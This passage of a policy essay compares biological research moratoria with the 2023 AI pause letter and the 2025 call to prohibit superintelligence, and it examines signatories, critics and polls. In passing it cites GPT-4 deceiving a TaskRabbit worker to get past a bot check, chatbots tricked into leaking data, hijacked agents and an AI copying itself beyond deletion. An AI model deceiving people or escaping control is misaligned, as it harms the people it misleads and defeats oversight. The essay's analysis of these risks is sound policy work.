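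The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned that suspension into a funding ban with no end date. It covers any biological agent, not just three kinds of virus. An experiment falls under the ban if it is intended to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as resistance to treatment, and could have "significant negative societal consequences". An independent board must review doubtful cases, and researchers who fail to report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit privately funded research. According to a footnote, stopping all of that research would require a new statute.

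Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, criticized the policy's wording, saying that agencies could apply it in ways "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the response to future outbreaks, as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, says that about half concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so this research could hardly cause the kind of pandemic that was used to justify the halt.

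### Editing human embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. Such changes are heritable because they are also present in the cells that become eggs or sperm. Berg and Singer had written in 1995 that nobody should even consider altering the human germline without clear medical benefit and complete assurance of safety. Chinese guidelines already forbade what He did, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019.

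In March 2019, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 other scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on using edited embryos, eggs or sperm to create children. They wanted every country to prohibit the practice for a fixed period of perhaps five years. The moratorium would allow laboratory research on embryos that nobody implanted, and treatments that edit a living patient's cells without affecting any descendants.

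Lander and colleagues argued that the technique was not yet safe and that a few scientists should not decide for everyone whether to alter human heredity. Under their proposal, a country could allow a particular use after the fixed period only if it had given public notice, consulted other countries, judged the use medically justified and established broad agreement among its own people, so improved accuracy alone would not be enough. The proposal therefore comes closer than the other cases to a halt on ethical grounds, although nobody has tested whether the ethical objection could sustain a halt after the safety problems were solved.

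Governments never adopted the moratorium as a joint agreement. Other leading scientists, including David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, preferred strict criteria to a formal moratorium. National laws did more to restrict the use of edited embryos. A 2020 survey by Baylis and others found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of them allowed exceptions. Since 2015, the US Congress has prevented the FDA from considering applications for clinical trials that would do this. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he planned to edit embryos, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. Commercial interest has nevertheless grown, and in 2025 an American company called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding for research into embryo editing. That year, three cell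 and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, and other researchers are trying to assemble living cells from simple parts.

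In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it either. If it found enough nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, it could spread through people, animals and plants, with no way to remove it. The scientists thought that building one would take at least a decade. One of them, Kate Adamala, had worked towards a mirror cell but stopped.

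The scientists who proposed that mirror life not be created set no end date. They would reconsider only if compelling evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they did not accept engineered safeguards as a substitute for that evidence. Scientists at Asilomar had relied on weakened bacteria to let research resume, but the mirror-life scientists thought that a safeguard might fail or someone else might remove it, and that one escape could be irreversible. They did not oppose making mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce, some of which may be useful as drugs.

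Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and the US National Academies began a study. The July 2026 policy then included creating mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding. According to 虎嗅网, no government has yet prohibited the work by law, and scientists disagree about a ban. Much of the disagreement is about how early to stop. In *Nature* in 2025, Ting Zhu, a biologist who makes mirror-image proteins, argued that research on mirror-image molecules should not be halted over an organism that remains far off. But a complete mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would be both valuable to drug makers and a large step towards a mirror cell. It will be clear whether the restraint works only if mirror bacteria become practical to build.

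### How far the analogy to AI goes

| Halt | Reason | What stops | Trigger | Exit condition | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | New infections or cancers | Two types of experiment | Success in splicing genes | Better evaluation or containment | Scientists and funders |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Laboratory escape | New federal funding for work on three kinds of virus | Laboratory accidents | New policy | Funding agencies |
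| Gain-of-function, 2026 | Laboratory escape and misuse | Federal funding for seven kinds of outcome | Presidential order | None | Funding agencies |
| Heritable editing, proposed 2019 | Safety and consent of society | Creating edited children | Births in China | Fixed period, then national conditions | National governments |
| Mirror bacteria, proposed 2024 | Uncontrollable spread | Creating mirror organisms | Progress towards synthetic cells | Compelling evidence of safety | Scientists and funders |

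AI mostly lacks the conditions that made these halts possible. In 1974 a few well-connected scientists could reach nearly everyone able to do the experiments, and most of those people depended on the same funder. A biologist who waited risked losing a discovery to a rival, but the rival was normally waiting too. An AI company that waits may lose customers, staff and investors. Frontier developers also spend mainly private money, so an AI version of the 2014 funding pause would stop very little.

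Even the well-known compliance with the 1974 moratorium covered only open science. In 1982 NIH's advisory committee decided that its guidelines need not forbid using recombinant DNA in biological weapons, because a 1972 treaty already banned such weapons. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty but was secretly using genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. Other countries learned the scale of the programme only after a scientist defected in 1989. Anyone who proposes an Asilomar-style worldwide halt to AI training has to explain how they would detect a government that signed and then cheated.

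Supporters of the analogy can reasonably reply that a frontier training run is easier to find than a bench experiment, because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. These requirements also limit such runs to a few developers, whereas many universities could afford the tens of thousands of dollars Berg spent adapting his laboratory. The argument does not extend to research into better algorithms, which may need little equipment.

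Their reply is weaker on money. Companies sent scientists to Asilomar and later followed the guidelines, and the US health secretary gave them another reason to comply by having the FDA approve recombinant products only if their makers had done so. This is good evidence that businesses will accept safety rules, but because the rules let the companies continue, it is poor evidence that businesses will stop. A halt on frontier AI would probably need a law with penalties rather than a letter from respected scientists.

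The objections about money and secrecy concern whether a halt would work, not whether it must assume that the technology could replace humanity. Nobody thought that *E. coli* or an edited child would do so. The warning about mirror bacteria is the strongest example, because it describes a possible worldwide catastrophe caused by something with no mind or goals. The same reasoning could apply to an AI system that copied itself across the internet faster than anyone could delete it, whatever its other abilities.

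The biological cases do not, however, support stopping a whole field just because its future is uncertain. The 1974 signatories named two types of experiment and described how each might cause disease, and the 2019 proposal did not restrict embryo research. Mirror bacteria are also easy to give up, because mirror molecules that cannot reproduce could provide most of the expected benefits. A cap on all large training runs, by contrast, would stop models that might be useful in medicine or science along with the dangerous ones. Its supporters therefore must show either that the dangerous abilities cannot be separated from the useful ones, or that the danger is great enough to justify losing both.

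## The 2023 open letter for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model open to the public, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from new technology, published its open letter. The signatories wanted laboratories to stop training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They were responding to the speed at which companies were building more powerful models, rather than to a particular accident or test result.

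According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter with advice from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists China's president, Xi Jinping, among the fake signatures that appeared before the institute began verifying them.

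### Four questions

The letter gives its reasons as four questions. Should people let machines flood the news with propaganda? Should they automate every job, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they risk losing control of civilization? The letter argues that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide these things for everyone. It also describes a race to build "digital minds" that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control.

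These passages, and the demands that follow them, depend on the successor framing to very different degrees.

| Passage | Needs the successor framing? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and untruth | No | People can spread both with existing tools |
| Automation of all jobs | No | A machine can take over work without taking over decisions |
| Nonhuman minds that replace us | Yes | This is the framing itself |
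| Loss of control of civilization | Mostly | One disobedient system would not be enough, though a few companies with very powerful tools might be |
| Decisions by "unelected tech leaders" | No | The complaint is about democracy |
| Systems nobody can predict or control | No | It would apply to any unreliable machine |
| No training beyond GPT-4 | No | Officials could apply it by measuring training runs |
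| Safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" | Depends | A successor is much harder to rule out than a faulty product |

Someone who sees AI only as a product could leave out the question about nonhuman minds and keep most of the letter. But the remaining reasons don't support the proposed pause well. The pause would have left existing products on the market, so propagandists could have kept using GPT-4. Propaganda and unemployment are reasons to stop training only if stronger models would make them much worse. The letter doesn't state this claim, but three weeks later the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) asserted it in one sentence. The fear that AI would replace humanity doesn't need this added claim, because nobody thought GPT-4 could do that.

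The complaint about unpredictability fits product law better. Larger models had shown what researchers call emergent capabilities, abilities that smaller models lacked and that nobody had planned. A developer that can't tell before training what a model will be able to do is like a drug company that hasn't given the FDA enough information to judge a trial. This complaint doesn't assume a successor either, but like any product-law case for stopping training, it needs an explanation of how a model could do damage before its release.

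In its FAQs, the institute said it assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that competes with the best humans at almost any task, was possible and would come sooner than many expected. It gave readers who thought AGI was hype other reasons for a pause. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model built to design medicines could design chemical weapons instead. OpenAI had documented that GPT-4 could trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers, into solving a test meant to keep bots out. And a person had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. These are good examples of product harms, but the pause would not have prevented any of them because they all involved models no more powerful than GPT-4.

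### The threshold and the exit

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered in its FAQs that training compute was a good proxy and that the pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not name one. OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4. *Policymaking in the Pause* relies on an outside estimate by the research group Epoch, which put GPT-4's training compute about 700% above that of the next largest model. If that was right, very few companies were close to the limit. A pause could have worked with a numerical compute threshold instead of a comparison with GPT-4.

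"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on the laboratories to carry out the pause themselves, publicly and in a way that others could verify, but did not explain how anyone would verify it. If the laboratories couldn't agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

The letter was also unclear about how the pause would end. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter made no provision for what would happen if the protocols weren't ready in time. In April the institute described its demand as a pause "until they have protocols in place". Under that description, the pause would last at least six months and end only when the protocols were in place, which is closer to an open-ended moratorium.

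"Beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard for a criminal conviction. In a footnote, the letter claims "ample legal precedent" for it, but the example it gives is much milder. The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, require that AI systems "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety risk". That is the language of product safety, where regulators allow cars and medicines that kill people every year because the risk is reasonable given the benefit. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000 might well meet the OECD's test but could hardly meet the letter's.

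The choice between the two standards decides whether the pause could ever have ended. Six months of work on audits might have satisfied the OECD's wording. But no company could have proved beyond a reasonable doubt that a general-purpose model was safe when, according to the letter, its makers couldn't predict what it would do. The letter also requires more confidence as the size of a system's possible effects increases. Modest evidence could be enough for a system that might spread falsehoods, while one that might replace humanity would require evidence close to certainty. So an official could have started the pause without any belief about whether AI might replace humanity, but would have needed one to decide when to lift it.

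### Why people signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked individual signatories for their views in *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for a university course. Newspapers had treated the signatories as a bloc. The students emailed 143 people: the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 by speaking to the students and the others by filling in online forms. The group included professors, company heads and retired academics from five continents.

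Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't believe any signatory expected one. A large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

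The signatories wanted their concerns to be heard. Some hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to push regulators to act or to make the public pay attention. They worried mostly about things that were already happening or looked close, such as convincing falsehoods, better phishing emails, people growing attached to chatbots, and a few firms becoming more powerful than most countries. Most signatories mentioned lost jobs.

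Several signatories reasoned about AI as an engineer would about any other product. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not just build one and let the public try it. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the industry's habits "bad engineering" and pointed out that regulation had made aviation both safe and innovative. James Koppel, a software researcher, was more concerned with extinction, and thought nobody should develop systems more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance that they would wipe out humanity. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, took a position between these. Developers usually release software, see what goes wrong and fix it, but he thought that with AI there might be "only one shot at getting something right".

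The sample is small, and only about a quarter of the people contacted replied. Signatories with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves than those who simply agreed. The institute had also approached many of these experts personally before publication, so the tens of thousands who signed later may have been more convinced. The finding about apocalyptic fears rests on the students' interpretation of what people told them, since their forms had no rating question about extinction. Still, 37 early signatories are enough to show that not everyone who signed saw AI as humanity's successor.

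It is less clear whether the signatories who rejected that idea wanted a halt. Perilli said he didn't want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, and Barto wanted strong rules for industry that didn't restrict research. But Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who talked mainly about work and corporate power, thought it would be "a particularly wise decision" to step back and let everyone breathe. So some people did support a pause mainly for ordinary reasons. Koppel, who feared extinction, wanted a permanent pause.

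### Replies from both sides

The first research the letter cites in support is a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which likens language models to parrots that string together probable words with no idea what they mean. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, did not welcome the citation. On 31 March they replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They wrote that harms from "so-called AI" come from the people and corporations that deploy it, and named worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and working conditions.

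Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks that would help people recognise synthetic media. But they objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds". If people think of a chatbot as a mind, they argued, they trust it too much and forget that its builders are responsible for what it does. On this view, describing AI as humanity's successor benefits its manufacturer. They also denied that the only choice was how fast to race, because companies had chosen to race for profit.

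Their point about responsibility weakens the letter less than it seems to. The drafters asked for "liability for AI-caused harm", and in April the institute proposed making developers of general-purpose systems strictly liable, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. A court could apply that rule whether or not anyone called the system a mind.

Two days earlier, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who later developed the view of AI as normal technology, had discussed the letter's four questions in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were serious concerns, but thought the drafters had chosen a speculative version of each and missed the real one.

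On propaganda, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the hard part had always been getting people to see the lies, not writing them. They thought the actual problem was careless users who trusted a machine built to produce plausible text. The technology site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, they thought GPT-4's exam results were weak evidence of its usefulness at work. But AI companies were already taking artists' work without payment, and people who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour. On existential risk, they wanted people to focus on security. Users had already tricked chatbots into leaking confidential information, and attackers might hijack an AI assistant to shut down systems or spread a worm across the internet.

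Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that a pause could work. In their view, the drafters had borrowed a "containment mindset" from nuclear weapons and cloning, but language models were far cheaper to build, and many people knew how. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model already ran on a 2020 laptop. They thought that new abilities and risks would now come mostly from connecting models to other software, which a limit on training would not affect. They recommended product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for search engines, personal assistants and medical tools.

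Their criticism of the remedy is strong where the harm comes from products already on sale, but weaker against the central worry behind the letter. The letter was meant to stop systems more powerful than GPT-4, so evidence that GPT-4 was overrated does not show that its successors would be harmless. The warning about security was a good one, but rules for finished applications would not have prevented the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which came out of a developer's own test of far more capable agents.

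Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign for the opposite reason. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that the proposed moratorium was better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He worried less about "human-competitive" AI than about what would come after it. He thought nobody could calculate in advance when AI would become dangerous, so a laboratory might cross that threshold without noticing. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent system with the methods of 2023, because its makers wouldn't know how to make it care about people. Engineers normally learn from failure, but he argued that nobody would survive the first serious failure of such a system. AI research had taken more than sixty years to produce the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman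 AI safe could easily take half as long.

Given that estimate, he wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Two days later he added that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons, and had meant that a threat of nuclear retaliation should not deter a conventional strike. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that attacking an outsider would be extraordinary, but he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

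Enforcement that risks nuclear war makes sense only if AI might kill nearly everyone, and readers disagreed about how likely that had to be. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All* wrote that the plan was reasonable for someone who put the chance of doom above 99% and "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. The second judgement seems too quick. If a halt would cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 5%, it would justify up to 15 percentage points of added risk of nuclear war, even if such a war were as bad as extinction. A critic who accepts the 20% therefore has to argue that the halt would remove little of the danger, or that the strikes would very probably start a war. A critic who puts the danger at one in a thousand can reject the plan without either argument.

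Kapoor and Narayanan, like Yudkowsky, objected to the letter's combination of a fear that AI would replace humans with a six-month delay. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the letter would stop the wrong thing, because if that fear is fantasy, a halt to training does little for people whom existing products are already harming. Yudkowsky agreed that training should stop, but thought that if the fear is justified, six months is nowhere near enough to learn how to control a superhuman system. The drafters had tried to gather as many supporters as possible, and any change that brought them closer to one set of critics would have driven them further from the other.

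A less ambitious argument for the pause avoids the dilemma. In *Policymaking in the Pause*, the institute wrote that a halt would "hold the moving target still" while governments caught up. This argument assumes that technology is outrunning the law, but it assumes nothing about digital minds. Six months is the wrong length for this purpose too, and the institute admitted that its proposals might take longer. European lawmakers were already negotiating the AI Act when the letter appeared, and the Act's powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, more than three years later.

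### What happened next

No laboratory paused. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed the company was training GPT-5. He said that it was not and would not for some time, but outsiders could not check this. In May Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who also signed, had told Struckman and Kupiec that companies were unlikely to pause, partly because none trusted the others to do so. Italy's privacy regulator, by contrast, got results from OpenAI within days, because it could rely on a law and impose fines.

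The institute's policy paper of 12 April was less dramatic than the letter. It contains seven recommendations:

- outside audits and certification before companies deploy high-risk systems;
- a risk assessment before anyone gets access to large amounts of computing power;
- national AI agencies;
- liability for harm;
- watermarks inside models, to trace leaks like that of Meta's LLaMA a month earlier;
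- more public money for safety research;
- standards for labelling AI-generated content, and laws making chatbots identify themselves.

For precedents it cites the ban on biological weapons, pauses in human genetic engineering, and the approval of new drugs.

Most of this is product regulation. The rule on computing power comes closest to a pause, because a developer could not begin a large training run until it had assessed the risks and planned how to reduce them. The rule resembles the FDA's control over the start of a drug trial and would have no end date. The recommendations also set a lower standard of proof than the letter. To get a certificate, a developer would have to show that it had taken "appropriate measures" and disclosed the remaining risks. The paper's introduction repeats "beyond a reasonable doubt" as the condition for ending the pause, but the phrase appears in the recommendations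 only in a passage about AI that helps lawyers, financial advisers and others with a legal duty to their clients.

At the end of May, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did sign a public warning. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers and executives had signed the one-sentence statement, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not ask anyone to stop work, and the same day the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) complained of "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". Fear of extinction and support for a pause were evidently easier to separate than critics of either had assumed. The heads of leading laboratories had endorsed the warning without calling for a pause, while most of the pause letter's signatories whom Struckman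 and Kupiec heard from did not share the fear, though they had backed a call for a pause.

By September the Future of Life Institute was asking for something closer to drug approval than to a pause. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) proposed that developers should have to prove powerful systems "safe, secure, and ethical" to get a licence to deploy them. The signatories it quoted still gave incompatible reasons for regulating AI. Harari compared AI to a fleet of alien spaceships that might enslave or exterminate humanity. Wozniak wanted a law that "holds human beings responsible" and stops bad people from using AI to do harm.

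Advocates were by then citing the letter more for its signatures than for its terms. The institute mentioned the letter's 30,000 supporters when it asked for licences. The organiser of an Effective Altruism Forum debate about pausing AI thought the letter unlikely to stop development, but credited it with drawing attention to the idea of slowing down. The number of signatures is decent evidence that many experts disliked the pace of AI in 2023, but poor evidence that they wanted a halt, since Vardi signed despite disagreeing with nearly every line.

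## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second call for a halt, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. In one sentence, the statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". It does not call for an end to sales of today's models.

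In a short preamble giving its reasons, the statement says that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity, but that many leading companies also intend to build superintelligence within a decade, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It lists fears that people will become economically useless and lose power, freedom, dignity and control, along with risks to national security and possible extinction. The statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that each opponent knows about the others.

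The statement has collected 71,390 signatures, more than twice as many as the 2023 letter. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names some of the first signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, two evangelical leaders and the Pope's adviser on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. People with such different views could agree on the statement partly because it leaves so much out.

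| Part | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Four questions, from propaganda to replacement | Fears from lost livelihoods to extinction |
| Object | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| Trigger | None; the pause was to start at once | None; the prohibition would come before the technology |
| Exit condition | At least six months, and shared safety protocols | Scientific consensus and strong public buy-in |
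| Enforcer | Laboratories, or governments if they failed | Not named |

A prohibition on superintelligence spares existing products, but it is harder to apply than the pause proposed in 2023. A company could then estimate whether its next model would need more computing power than GPT-4. Under the 2025 wording, it is unclear whether a company is developing superintelligence if it trains a model only slightly better than its last one, as a step towards superintelligence five years later. If that counts, the prohibition covers most frontier work. Otherwise, it might take effect only when a company is about to succeed.

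Supporters did not agree on what to call the demand. In the institute's press release, its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said experts "want to ban it". Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Fortune (2025) called it a moratorium. The demand is closest to a ban, since it has conditions for repeal but no planned end.

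The sentence does not mention AI replacing humanity, but a ban on superintelligence suits some fears better than others. It is the wrong ban for someone worried that AI will help terrorists make a virus, because a system could do that while being worse than people at most other work. It makes more sense for someone who expects a system that outperforms everyone to take control, leave no paid work, or make its owner too powerful. A consensus that superintelligence was controllable would answer only the fear of a takeover. People worried about jobs or the owner's power would have to rely on the condition of public buy-in.

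The signatories' comments are just as mixed. Prince Harry wanted AI to "serve humanity, not replace it". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising, but these are problems with existing products, which the prohibition would not cover.

### What the polls measured

The institute released a poll with the statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the consultancy Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, with examples including outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. The description mentioned enormous benefits as well as extreme risks, but it also said that many researchers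 think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within weeks. Many respondents were probably forming an opinion on the spot.

When asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 30% of survey respondents said it never should be, and 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds these to get its headline figure of 64%. That total is a fair measure of opposition to building superintelligence now, but a poor measure of support for the statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition, because nearly half of the 64% would not lift it even if the technology were safe.

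Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" is looser. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, and he appears to have reached 95% by counting everyone else. That group includes about 11% who were content with normal business processes, as well as people who gave ambiguous answers or were unsure.

The institute emphasised that replacement and extinction were among the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI. In the full results, 66% rated possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, and 65% said the same of concentrated power. That one-point difference is too small to be meaningful in a survey of this size, so the poll provides no evidence that public opposition depends on framing AI as humanity's successor.

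In separate questions, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, about as many wanted rules like those for pharmaceuticals, and 64% wanted an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe. Because the questions were separate, respondents could support all three. Heavy regulation and an immediate pause were the most popular among those who knew least about what current AI can do, yet 39% of this group also supported unrestricted development. Some people evidently agree with whatever a pollster proposes, so questions that force a choice are better evidence.

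*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. In the poll, 66% preferred mandatory safety standards, while 21% preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's. Yet 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled, which is close to the 2025 demand. These answers are compatible because the ban in the question would have stopped much more than superintelligence. They suggest that Russell's description of the statement would win more support among voters than Tegmark's.

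Polls by organisations with no stake in the campaign point the same way. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave Americans four options for what US companies should do. Thirty per cent said companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 adults in an AP-NORC poll that September thought AI was developing too fast.

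Quinnipiac also found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents. A politician who wants the widest support for controls would therefore do better to start with misuse.

### The campaign that followed

The campaign soon reached the British Parliament. ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, wants a worldwide ban on AI that could outsmart and overpower people. On 26 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, asked how the government planned to regulate superintelligence. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answered that people still disagree about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Three days later Lord Hunt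 opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026).

In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt argued that an arms race could make even the leading countries lose control of their own military systems. He wanted Britain to lead because it had helped negotiate treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and landmines. He also cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Getting them to join is the main difficulty. In the Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, another peer called a moratorium highly desirable but doubted that it was possible while Donald Trump was president. A former defence secretary was less cautious in a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, where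 he called for a prohibition and compared the scale of the threat to nuclear war.

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues openly from the risk of extinction, stating in its subtitle that no country has an interest in building AI "that could wipe out humanity". Miotti also discussed comparisons with tobacco regulation in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. Tobacco is a useful example of an industry that lobbied against controls, but it is a weak precedent for prohibiting something in advance, because governments restricted cigarettes only after decades of evidence that they killed people.

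In the United States, the Future of Life Institute, best known for warning about superintelligence, broadened its message and took up consumer protection work. On 4 March 2026 it announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles shared by conservative, progressive and civil society groups. Five days later it announced a partnership with Florida to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companion apps.

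World leaders discussed the subject at the United Nations in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) gives the institute's account of the week. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland wanted stronger controls, but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

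Nobody in this account asked for a prohibition of superintelligence. But Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published the same day as the Security Council briefing. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, welcomed the leaders' words but wanted legislation. He asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for harm and executives criminally liable, exclude companies that could not meet basic safety requirements, and halt recursive self-improvement.

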